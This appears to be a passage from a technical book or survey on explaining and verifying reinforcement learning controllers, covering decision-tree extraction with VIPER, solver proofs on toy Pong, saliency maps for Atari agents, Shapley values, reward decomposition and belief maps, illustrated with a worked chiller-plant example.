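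DAgger still counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) use a small example to show how this can favor a worse student. A corridor has a large prize below the second square from the left, nothing in the leftmost square, and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The teacher walks left and then steps down to the large prize. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher at every step but one and wins nothing, while a student that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but wins nearly as much as the teacher.

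Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore weights each state by what a mistake there could cost:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the value of the action the network would take, so the weight is the gap between the network's value estimates for the best and worst actions. Suppose a pole balanced on a cart is nearly upright, and the best push has a value of 100 and the worst 99. The weight is then 1. If the pole is about to fall and the wrong push ends the game, the values might be 100 and 0, and the weight is 100. VIPER repeatedly runs the current tree, adds the states it reaches to the record along with the network's action for each, samples a new training set from the record in proportion to the weights, and fits a new tree. Finally, it keeps the tree that performs best.

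When a network outputs only action probabilities and has no Q, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability instead. The weight then mostly reflects the network's confidence in its choice, which may be a poor guide to how much the choice matters.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is left of some point, and each path through them ends in an action. The size of a tree is its number of nodes, counting both questions and endpoints. VIPER produced these trees:

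| Task | Nodes | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole while moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Running with a simulated two-legged robot, the half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The scores in the first three rows are the highest possible. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly. VIPER scored 20 with a tree of 127 nodes, but it too needed many more nodes to gain the last point.

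### What the solver proved about Pong

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because software can prove properties of them. Their toy Pong has no opponent. The ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen, and the player loses if the ball gets past the paddle at the bottom. Five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position.

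The researchers wanted to prove that if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it always returns there within a fixed number of steps. The same guarantee would then apply after each return, so the player would never lose. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for a trip down and back. The ball's movement and the tree's choices both follow simple linear rules within each region of states, so the researchers could give the whole problem to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. They used it to search for a starting position from which the ball does not come back.

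Z3 found a counterexample: when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it. The tree had earned a perfect score over 50 test games despite this flaw. The researchers examined the case by hand and found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added one question at the top of the tree so that it chose a safer action there. They also tried making the paddle slightly longer instead. After either repair, Z3 proved in less than five seconds that the controller never loses.

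The proof covers a frictionless game with a minimum ball speed, described by equations the researchers wrote themselves. They had no such equations for Atari Pong, so they could only test how far the inputs could change before the tree changed its action. This took under three seconds for each of five states. An established tool running the same test on a neural network with the same inputs took 12 seconds to 11 minutes on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

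The researchers used the Z3 solver to prove that the pole-balancing tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps in a simplified model of the physics. They also tested whether a controller settles the cart and pole at a fixed point over time. Neither the tree trained for this version of the task nor its teacher network did. Both still had perfect scores because the reward depended only on the pole not falling. The researchers had to train a new tree using a conventional control method with a stability guarantee as the teacher.

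The readable driving program also allowed proofs. Verma and colleagues proved that the acceleration command always lies between −54.53 and 53.03, but this result is of little use because the simulator limits commands to a much narrower range.

A later method, *VESPA* (2026), checks an existing decision tree by following whole boxes of states through it. The tree's tests split each box into pieces, and every state in a piece gets the same action. VESPA then computes where each piece goes next, checks the result against the safety limits, and repeats this for a chosen number of steps. Like the toy Pong proof, this depends on a correct model of how the system moves.

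### When the readable version must be in control

The original network for toy Pong did not have the flaw that Z3 found in its tree. If the network had lost a game, an investigator who treated the tree as an account of the network might have wrongly blamed the swinging paddle. Bastani and colleagues also note that they couldn't rule out other flaws in the network. Proving that the repaired tree never loses does not rule them out.

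A surrogate's fidelity is usually measured as the share of states in which it picks the same action as the network. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), a study of how people understand explanations, used trees that matched the underlying policy in at least 99 percent of sampled test states and treated them as accurate representations of it. That is reasonable for a study on simple two-coordinate policies, but a surrogate that agreed with the Trane controller on 99 percent of its 288 daily decisions would still differ from it about three times a day. Those differences could easily cluster in unusual conditions, where training data is scarce and accidents tend to happen.

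VIPER's weights help with this only where the network's value estimates reflect the danger. If a network causes a crash because it wrongly assigns about the same value to every action, that state's weight is close to zero, and VIPER will hardly train the tree on it. The tree may then act differently from the network in the state an investigator cares about.

The tree's inputs can also differ from the network's. The Atari Pong network takes images as input, but its tree receives the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers. If the network loses a point because it misreads the image, the tree can't reproduce the error.

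An investigator can start by running the surrogate on the recorded states from the accident. If it picks a different action from the network, it can't explain what the network did. If it picks the same action, it may still do so for a different reason. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021) points out that one can't directly compare the questions in a tree with the weights of a network, so it scrambles the inputs that matter most to the tree and checks whether the network's behaviour changes too. This can show that both depend on the same inputs, but they could still use them differently.

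A surrogate is enough to get a rough idea of a policy, or to suggest explanations that engineers then test on the network itself. The readable version has to run the system when someone relies on a proof about its behaviour, when the operator must be able to say exactly which rule produced an action, or when engineers want to fix a fault by editing a rule, as Bastani and colleagues did with the extra question. Running the system on the readable version removes the problem of fidelity, but the rules can still be bad and the sensors can still be wrong.

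### How much of a tree a person can read

To explain one action chosen by a tree with 769 nodes, people only need to follow one path, which would take at most nine questions if the tree were perfectly balanced. To know what the controller will do in general, they would have to take in all 385 endpoints, and few people could. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly says that people can always find the rules that led to one of VIPER's actions, but that its deep trees are too much for them to work through themselves.

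Kohler and colleagues measure the two kinds of reading separately, without human subjects. They first write every policy as plain Python with each step explicit, so that networks and trees are in the same form. They use the time a computer takes to choose one action to represent the effort of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes to represent the effort of reading all of it. Trees did better than networks on time, but a small network could beat a tree on size. The researchers argue that this fits earlier findings about what people can understand. These are still measurements of computers, and they don't capture the things that make a rule easy for a person, such as inputs with familiar meanings.

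Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, count endpoints and try to remove as many as they can. Their best method records how often the controller visits each node and removes the least visited ones in batches. After each removal it runs the controller again and undoes the change if the reward has dropped too far. On a continuous version of a lunar-landing task, where 200 points is the usual mark for solving it, the trees scored as follows:

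| Endpoints | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 endpoints did much better than the one with 116, so a smaller tree isn't always a worse controller. But the standard deviations are large, and even a tree that passes on average will have many poor landings.

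Ringer and Tokic found that some rarely visited nodes were crucial to the reward, so their method tests every removal. But if a dangerous situation never comes up in the test runs, the test can't show that a node was needed for it, and pruning the tree to make it readable could remove a rule that would have prevented an accident.

No study has established how many nodes a tree can have before it stops being readable. Ringer and Tokic accept that a larger tree with clear inputs may be easier to read than a smaller one, and they call for user studies. *ReShap* (2026) includes a user study that asks people four questions about a decision tree with specific input values and records their answers, response times and trust ratings. The best way to find the limit for a particular plant is probably to ask its operators to predict the controller's next action and see how often they are right.

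Another approach is to show people less at a time. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces one large tree with a hierarchy of small ones. It first sorts states by risk. States are "critical", for example, if only some actions are too risky, and "dangerous" if all are. Readers can then move from the general risk to particular cases. An operator could start with the critical states, where the choice of action matters most.

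### What readability costs on control tasks

How well a tree performs compared with the network it copies depends heavily on the task. Ringer and Tokic copied ten trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 endpoints. On most tasks the trees scored about as well as the networks. On one lunar-landing task the tree scored 233 points to the network's 149, perhaps because the network had fitted its training too closely. On two walking and running tasks the trees lost about half the reward. The half-cheetah tree, for example, scored 5,023 to the network's 8,898.

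Many methods train a complex policy and then convert it into a readable tree, and some of the loss in performance comes from this conversion. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, which trains the tree directly on the reward, using the same kind of algorithm that trains neural networks. People read the same tree that was trained, so it can't misrepresent an earlier policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that SYMPOL was consistently among the best readable policies on control tasks, and far ahead of other tree methods on several of them. It also warns that trees may not suit tasks governed by physical relationships. Each decision in such a tree tests a single input, so a rule that depends on position and speed together has to be built from many small steps.

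A readable heating controller would be useful to operators like those at the Trane sites, and small decision trees can work if the questions are in the right places. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) copied a trained controller into trees with 3 to 31 questions, using two months of data, and tested them on another 14 days. Given enough questions, trees that grew deeper only on some branches came closer to the original controller's reward than full trees with the same number of questions.

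Kohler and colleagues found that no type of policy was best on every task. A small network gave the best balance of reward and readability on lunar landing, and a tree did on Pong. Policies could often be simplified up to a point without losing reward, and in Pong a policy had to be somewhat simple to win. The number of inputs most affected how readable a good policy could be. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which the researchers represented with 20 inputs, and the half-cheetah, with 17. None of their simple policies reached the score that counts as solving Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs.

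## Input-importance maps for Atari agents and the tests of what they show

Networks that play Atari games from the screen image have far more inputs than the Pong trees. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained networks on frames of 80 by 80 pixels, or 6,400 inputs at every step. Nobody could read a rule with that many inputs, so they left the networks in control and measured which parts of the image the networks' choices depended on.

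An input-importance map is a feature attribution, a set of scores for how much each input contributed to an action or value. When the inputs are pixels, researchers usually draw the scores over the screen as a heat map, called a saliency map. The map is a post-hoc explanation, so researchers have to check that it is faithful to the policy.

### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

To score one spot on the screen, Greydanus and colleagues blur the area around it and leave the rest sharp:

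I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

I is the current frame and A is a blurred copy of it. M is a mask of weights, close to 1 at the chosen spot and fading to 0 further away, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The researchers chose a blur because a plain grey square would add edges and a colour that the network might react to. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position uncertain without adding a new object.

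They then give the network the altered frame and calculate the score for that spot, (i, j):

S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Here u is a list of numbers, one per action, from which the network calculates its action probabilities. Suppose the numbers for three actions are 2, 1 and 0, which gives the first action a probability of 67 percent. If a blur changes them to 1, 1 and 0, that probability falls to 42 percent and the blurred spot gets a score of 0.5. The researchers repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 spots per frame. They also used the same procedure to make a second map, for the network's estimate of the value of each situation.

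### A memorised shot, a planted hint and some ignored ghosts

The Pong network beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. The researchers watched it play and thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But in the map, the network's output depended on its own paddle as the ball approached, and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that it had memorised a precise series of moves, which works because the ball and opponent always respond to the same moves in the same way.

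Another possible reading is that the network was using the ball's path from memory, since it had a memory of earlier frames and the blur affected only the latest one. In a preliminary test, Greydanus and colleagues found that the Pong network was most sensitive to changes in its memory just before the ball reached the paddle.

The researchers also tested the maps on a case where they knew the answer. They added a few pixels at the top of each frame that encoded the move an expert network would make, and trained a network to copy the expert. They trained a control network with random values in those pixels. Both networks scored at least as well as humans, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. But the maps clearly differed in all three games tested, because the first network relied on the added pixels.

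Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of the two networks playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. At first, 35.5 percent picked the control network as having the more robust strategy. After the same students saw the videos with saliency maps, 58.1 percent did.

In Ms. Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze, the trained networks played badly. The maps suggested that several networks relied on how cleared corridors looked and ignored the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, where they found a weakness that the maps hadn't revealed. The networks lost no points when a ghost caught them.

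### Claims tested by changing the game

By 2019 many papers had used saliency maps to explain what agents, the programs that choose the actions, were doing. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims based on these maps from 11 papers. Forty were proposed explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three claims came with any further experiment. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

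Atrey and colleagues proposed stating each claim in three parts: an object is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise something about it, and this leads to a certain behaviour. A researcher can then change the object and see whether the map changes as the claim implies. The team did this in ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers change the game's state and then draws the new picture. They trained their own agents and tested three claims with the blur map, a map made by hiding whole objects, and a map made from gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change in each pixel.

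The first claim was that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels, which are gaps through the bricks. A player who opens one can send the ball above the bricks, where it bounces around and scores quickly. The gap was highly salient in the maps. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways, and in another test moved the ball and paddle as well. The saliency weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, so it depended heavily on where the gap was. If the agent had recognised tunnels in general, the saliency should have moved with the gap. The researchers measured only the map after each change, not where the agent sent the ball, so an agent might still aim at tunnels in one part of the screen.

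The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide to a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, so the display apparently affected its play. But the display's saliency followed much the same course in every version, so someone looking only at the maps couldn't have told which changes did the most harm. For the blur maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between −0.10 and −0.02.

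The third claim was that the agent avoided enemies by recognising those nearby. During ordinary play, nearby enemies were slightly more salient in the blur maps, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one of the five was statistically significant. The other kinds of map did not support the claim any better.

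These results show that people can infer a convincing but wrong explanation from a map. They don't refute what Greydanus and colleagues wrote about their own agents, which were different networks.

### Why a correct map can mislead

A saliency map can correctly show how much a blur changed the network's output and still poorly explain why the network acted, partly because the same pixels can have several meanings. The Breakout gap is both a tunnel and a dark patch at a particular place on the screen, and a blur removes both. Separating them requires changing the game.

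The blur can also produce an image that would never occur in the game. The network was not trained on images of a smeared ball, so its response to one may reveal little about how it uses a sharp one.

The formula can exaggerate a region's importance. If a blur changes the three numbers in the earlier example from 2, 1 and 0 to 3, 2 and 1, the action probabilities stay the same, but the score is 1.5. That is three times the score for the blur that cut the first action's probability from 67 to 42 percent.

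Blurring one place at a time can also miss important inputs. If two parts of the screen contain the same information, the network may be able to use either one. Blurring only one then changes nothing, so both get low scores even though the network needs one of them. To detect this, researchers have to remove inputs in combination.

### Sharing the credit between two inputs

Shapley values score inputs by testing such combinations. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides the outcome of a joint effort among the players. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the formula for input i:

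φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

C runs over every group of inputs that leaves out i, n is the number of inputs, and v(C) is the expected output when only the inputs in C are known. With two inputs, the formula averages how much input i adds when it comes first and when it comes second.

The invented cooling plant ran two chillers in its third hour, when the water was at 10 degrees and the load was 7. It averaged 1.6 chillers over all five hours, so the two inputs must together account for the difference of 0.4. To calculate each input's share, an analyst must decide what to assume about an unknown input. The analyst can either average over the recorded hours that match the known input or fill in the unknown input from any of the five hours, as if temperature and load were unrelated.

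| Known inputs | Expected chillers, matching hours only | Expected chillers, any hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Temperature is 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Load is 7 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

In the first version, each input adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets 0.2. In the second version, the temperature gets 0.4 and the load gets 0. The second version matches the rule, which reads only the temperature. The first gives half the credit to the load, which the controller never uses, because the load happened to rise with the temperature.

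But the second version also has a weakness, because it pairs a load of 7 with water at 8 degrees, a combination that never occurred in the record. This does no harm with a simple rule, but a network may respond strangely to such a combination, as it may to a blurred screen. Beechey and colleagues prefer to account for the relationships between inputs, and they criticise earlier studies for using SHAP, a popular software package for estimating Shapley values, which treats the inputs as independent. The plant example shows that their approach also has a drawback for an investigator who wants to know what the controller used.

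### Explaining an action, a value or the agent's performance

Beechey and colleagues argue that researchers have often used Shapley values without being clear about what they were explaining. They distinguish three things.

An explanation of an action divides the probability that the agent chooses it among the agent's inputs. Suppose a navigation agent turns left at a junction if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't. The sign rightly gets a large share of the credit for the left turn, but it doesn't affect how well the agent does, because both routes are equally short.

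Explaining a value means dividing the agent's prediction of future reward among its inputs. Suppose an agent moves through a two-by-two grid with the goal beyond the upper row. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 10, so the total is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper. If the agent's position is unknown, the expected total is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces this to 8, and learning its column changes nothing, so the row scores −0.5 and the column 0. But the best move is up from every square, so the agent would earn the same reward without seeing either coordinate.

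To explain performance, the researchers hide inputs from the agent and calculate how much reward it would actually earn. The agent then acts on the average of what it would do in all the situations that match the inputs it can still see. In the grid, both coordinates now score 0. An input can also score negatively, which means that seeing it makes performance worse. In a simulated taxi task, the destination scored negatively before the passenger was picked up, because an agent that knew the destination but not the passenger's location was more likely to drive to the wrong place.

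*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) develops separate explanations for behaviour, outcomes and predictions. An investigator could use the behaviour explanation to find out which input led to a turn, and the outcome explanation to find out whether that input affected the result. The outcome explanation needs many more calculations, and Beechey and colleagues computed it exactly only in small simulated tasks.

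### A controller for industrial air compressors

Physical plants often have fewer inputs than a video game, and engineers know roughly what each input should do. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for the compressed-air supply of a tool factory. The controller reads the air pressure, a forecast of demand for the next 5 to 25 seconds and the current level of each compressor, and sets how much air the compressors should deliver.

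The researchers first held the pressure fixed and raised the forecast demand, much like the sensitivity tests in the Trane trials. At lower pressures, the controller set a higher air output as demand rose, in steps that resembled switching on one compressor after another. The researchers then used SHAP and found that pressure mattered most, usually followed by the first forecast. At the lowest pressure with no demand expected, for example, pressure added 5.55 to the controller's output and the forecast subtracted 5.24, in the study's scaled units, so the two nearly cancelled out. An engineer can easily check that both effects were in the right direction.

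SHAP and gradients did not always agree on how much each input mattered. With three compressors and a three-step forecast, both ranked pressure first. On a scale where pressure scores 1, the first compressor's level scored 0.28 with SHAP but 0.08 with gradients, while the first forecast scored 0.27 with SHAP and 0.32 with gradients. One possible reason is that a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and can miss a sudden step, such as a compressor switching on. An investigator's conclusion about whether that compressor's level mattered could therefore depend on which method they used.

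Bezold and colleagues call the policy physically plausible and operationally safe. The attributions support the claim of plausibility better than the claim of safety, because they cover sampled moments and can't show what would happen over many hours or in a rare emergency. The reported energy saving of about 4 percent comes from a single day of recorded factory data, not from running the controller on the plant.

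The researchers also applied SHAP to a controller that had barely begun training. SHAP ranked one of the compressor levels as the most important input, ahead of pressure. They conclude that attributions are informative only for a reasonably competent policy. This seems too strict for incident work, since a strange ranking may be the first sign that a policy is bad. Investigators would still need a test to tell whether the ranking reflects a real fault or a weakness of the attribution method.

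### A flight controller that kept changing

In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Increase Transparency of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), van Zijl used SHAP to write down a learned controller's rule. The controller flew a simulated Cessna Citation, a small business jet, and continued to learn during the flight. Van Zijl found that simple linear rules, in which the control surfaces move in proportion to changes in the inputs, could represent its strategy accurately in a simulated flight.

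De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same type of controller close to a stall, where the wings lose lift and the aircraft no longer responds in such a regular way. To their surprise, the SHAP values still fell on straight lines. They used the slopes of those lines to reconstruct the rule for the elevator, the surface that tilts the nose up or down:

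elevator = e₀ + c₁ × pitch rate + c₂ × angle of attack + c₃ × pitch angle + c₄ × desired pitch rate

Here e₀ is the elevator's setting for steady flight. The researchers fed recorded flight data into this rule and into similar rules for the ailerons and rudder, which control roll and yaw, and compared the results with what the controller had done. The aileron and rudder rules matched closely, but the elevator rule did not. In one manoeuvre its values were mostly wrong except around recoveries from a stall, and in another it missed an entire oscillation.

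SHAP had analysed the network at a single moment, but the network's weights kept changing. They changed by less than 10 percent of the largest weight during the period studied, which was enough to make the explanation wrong. When the researchers divided the first manoeuvre into ten shorter periods and analysed each separately, the reconstruction fitted much better. Some of this improvement may come simply from having 40 slopes instead of four. But the slopes did change between periods, and the lines bent slightly during the stalls and recoveries. The controller therefore mostly followed a linear rule that it kept adjusting.

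SHAP also showed that the controller hardly used the yaw rate, which is how fast the nose swings left or right. In a test of roll control, the yaw rate changed the ailerons by about 0.01 degrees at most, compared with about 1 degree for the roll rate. As with the ignored ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, the low score was traced to something missing from the objective, since the reward did not include the yaw rate. The yaw rate slowly increased during the flight, and De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen warn that this could eventually cause problems.

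### Using attributions after an incident

Investigators can use feature attributions mainly to choose what to test. If an attribution suggests that a controller ignored an input that should have mattered, or depended on one that should not have, the next step is to change that input in a realistic way and see whether the action changes. Beechey and colleagues advise people to test their ideas about why a feature matters before acting on them. Finding out whether a different action would have prevented the accident requires replaying the run.

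Some errors don't show up in attribution scores. If a thermometer reads 3 degrees too low and the controller runs too few chillers, an attribution may correctly show that the temperature reading was the main reason, but it won't show that the reading was wrong. The investigator has to compare the thermometer with other sensors.

The investigator also needs the version of the controller that was running during the incident. This is easy to overlook with systems that keep learning, such as the Delft flight controller or BCOOLER, whose networks Google's engineers retrained every day. Unless someone saves the weights along with the sensor log, an attribution made a week later may explain a different policy.

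## Reading a controller's intentions from rewards, forecasts and internal plans

A feature attribution can show that a high water temperature made a controller start a second chiller, but not what starting it was meant to achieve. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argued that earlier work on explaining learned policies showed what in the present situation led to an action but left out the outcome the action was supposed to bring about.

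A policy is software and may not want anything, so "intention" needs a definition. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the third hour at the invented plant, the policy ran two chillers instead of one, which made the water colder and raised the electricity bill. If one chiller could have made the water equally cold, running one would have been at least as good, so the policy intended the colder water. If running one chiller had cost as much as running two, it would still have been the worse choice, so the higher bill was a side effect.

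Applying this test requires knowing which outcomes the policy favors and what it predicts each action will do. Researchers have tried to find this out by splitting the reward into its parts, recording the future states the policy predicts, and looking for plans inside the network.

### Splitting an action value into reasons

A controller for heating or cooling usually has to balance several goals. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes the typical reward as a weighted sum of energy cost and a penalty for uncomfortable temperatures. The ratio of the weights sets the trade-off, and the controller maximises the sum as written. Each action value also combines the goals into a single number, so an operator who sees −12 for one action and −18 for another can't tell which goal made the difference.

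Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the parts separate. If the reward is a sum of types c, the action value is a sum over the same types:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Each Q_c is the expected total future reward of one type after the action. Suppose a learned controller runs the invented plant, with penalties for energy use, water temperatures near or over the limit, and chiller wear. In the second hour, the water is at 9 degrees and the controller runs one chiller.

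| Action | Energy | Limit | Wear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chiller | −10 | −2 | 0 | −12 |
| Two chillers | −16 | −1 | −1 | −18 |
| Advantage of one chiller | +6 | −1 | +1 | +6 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row a reward difference explanation. A reward with ten types would give ten such differences, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons needed to settle the choice. Write Δ_c for the difference in type c. The calculation has three steps:

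1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action, ignoring their signs. The only one here is the limit, so the total is d = 1.
2. Find the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than d. Energy is enough, since 6 > 1.
3. Take the smallest advantage out of that set and call the remaining sum v. Then find the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than v. Without energy nothing is left, so v = 0, and the limit's 1 is enough.

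The explanation is that one chiller saves energy but does slightly worse on the limit, and it leaves out wear. The third step matters more when several advantages are needed. With advantages of 5 and 3 against disadvantages of 4 and 2, the explanation needs both advantages to exceed the total disadvantage of 6, and both disadvantages to show why the advantage of 5 would not have been enough alone.

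The operator can see how little weight the limit carries in this decision. With the other values unchanged, two chillers would score better only if the limit counted more than seven times as much. In the recorded run, the water went over the limit three hours later.

However, a small value for the limit can have different causes. The −2 could come from a penalty of 4 and a 50 percent chance of a breach, or from a penalty of 40 and a 5 percent chance. The error is in the objective if the penalty is too low, and in the prediction if the penalty is right but breaches are much more likely than 5 percent. To tell which, an investigator would have to look up the penalty in the reward and check how often breaches really happened.

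An owner can also remove the limit from the reward and enforce it as a hard constraint outside the controller, as the engineers did with BCOOLER. The limit then no longer appears among the reasons for the controller's choices, so the operator needs to see which actions the constraint removed.

### Getting the parts right

The separate values are useful only if they describe the policy that actually runs. An earlier method, hybrid reward architecture (HRA), trains each part as if all future actions would serve that part alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the best next action according to the total, and use it to update every part:

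a⁺ = the action with the highest Σ_c Q_c(s′, a)

Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

Here s′ is the next state and r_c is the reward of type c just received. The researchers proved that the parts converge to the correct values when the controller stores them in a table and training meets the usual conditions. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, so the researchers trained some on a small grid world with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, where they could calculate the correct values. The error in the parts fell to nearly zero with their method but stayed large with HRA.

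In the square directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until the game ended. Its separate values revealed that the estimate for gold was based on the agent collecting gold after hitting the wall, while the estimate for treasure was based on it stepping up to the treasure. The total therefore included both rewards, although the agent collected neither.

Juozapaitis and colleagues split the reward of a lunar-landing task into eight types. Four were shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as a reward for getting closer to the landing pad. An agent trained with their method landed safely, but near the pad its choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards for speed and distance, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. The agent's caution seems to come from the shaping rewards, so a developer would want to know this before changing them.

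In the HRA version, some penalties had large positive values, which is impossible because a penalty can only subtract from the score. The researchers traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. Adam produced small positive values early in training, and the learning rule used these as targets and made them grow. A single total would have hidden the wrong sign. Splitting the values led the developers to the origin of the error, but they were experts examining their own agents in small simulated tasks. *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested charts of the separate values on non-experts.

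Later projects applied the idea to robots (*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations*, 2023) and to video compression for extended-reality headsets (*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*, 2024). *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) used HRA and checked that it learned to drive on a simulated highway about as well as a method with undivided rewards. This check covered only driving performance, so the values learned for each part of the reward could still be wrong.

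### The future a controller learned to expect

Even correct parts don't show which events the controller expects. An energy value of −10 could mean steady use all afternoon or one expensive hour. Yau and colleagues argue that nobody can work out the expected events from action values after training. In their example, an agent can go up or down from its starting point, and each route leads to a reward of 2. Both first moves therefore have a value of 2, and the number doesn't show which route the agent expects to take. Their theorem applies wherever several policies are equally good.

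The argument rules out recovering the future from values alone. Someone who also has the policy and an accurate simulator can run the policy and see which states it reaches. But Yau and colleagues want to know which future states contributed to the values during training. Those can differ from the states the policy would reach now, for instance if conditions have changed.

They therefore record the expected states while the agent learns. For each state and action, a "belief map" H holds the number of times the agent expects to visit every state and take every action afterwards, with later visits discounted. Its update rule copies the one for action values, with visits in place of rewards:

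H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1₍s,a₎ + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The map 1₍s,a₎ has a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest value in the next state. Because the two rules match, multiplying every expected visit by its reward and summing the results gives exactly Q(s, a). Yau and colleagues proved that this holds throughout training if the agent uses tables that start at zero and the reward depends only on state and action.

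Suppose the invented plant's controller trained only on mild days, when the load was always 4, and lost one point per hour for each running chiller. The table compares what it would forecast from the second hour to the fifth with what happened, without discounting.

| Water at start of hour | Chillers | Expected visits | Actual visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
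| 11 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The expected visits add up to a value of −5, and the real run lost 7 points. An investigator could learn very little from the −5 alone, but the map shows no expected visits to states with water above 10 degrees, which suggests that the error came from the training data.

Yau and colleagues found a similar case in blackjack, where players draw cards and lose if they go over 21. They trained one agent properly and another on a small, fixed set of past games. The second agent stopped drawing too early, and its map showed that it overestimated the chance of going over 21.

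In a simulated taxi task, the maps first showed several possible routes and narrowed to one as the taxi drove. Comparing the best and second-best actions at one point revealed two equally good routes, as in the argument about values. On a pole-balancing task, the map was much more spread out than the path the agent actually took. Yau and colleagues think this was because the agent received its position and speed only in coarse steps, so the same reading could lead to many futures. A difference between the map and the actual run therefore may not indicate an error.

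The maps also grow quickly. The taxi task has 500 states and 6 actions, so a table of action values needs 3,000 numbers, but a full set of belief maps needs 9 million. A neural network can learn an approximate map, but then the proof no longer applies. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to make harmful repairs or hold the wrong party accountable. For larger problems, they suggest mapping concepts that people understand instead of full states. At a plant, one such concept might be "water over the limit".

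In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) present a method that learns the expected outcomes of the chosen action and its alternatives over a fixed number of future steps. An operator can compare the forecast for the chosen action with what happens, much as a facility manager could check BCOOLER's 15-minute predictions against meter readings.

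### Running the policy in a learned world model

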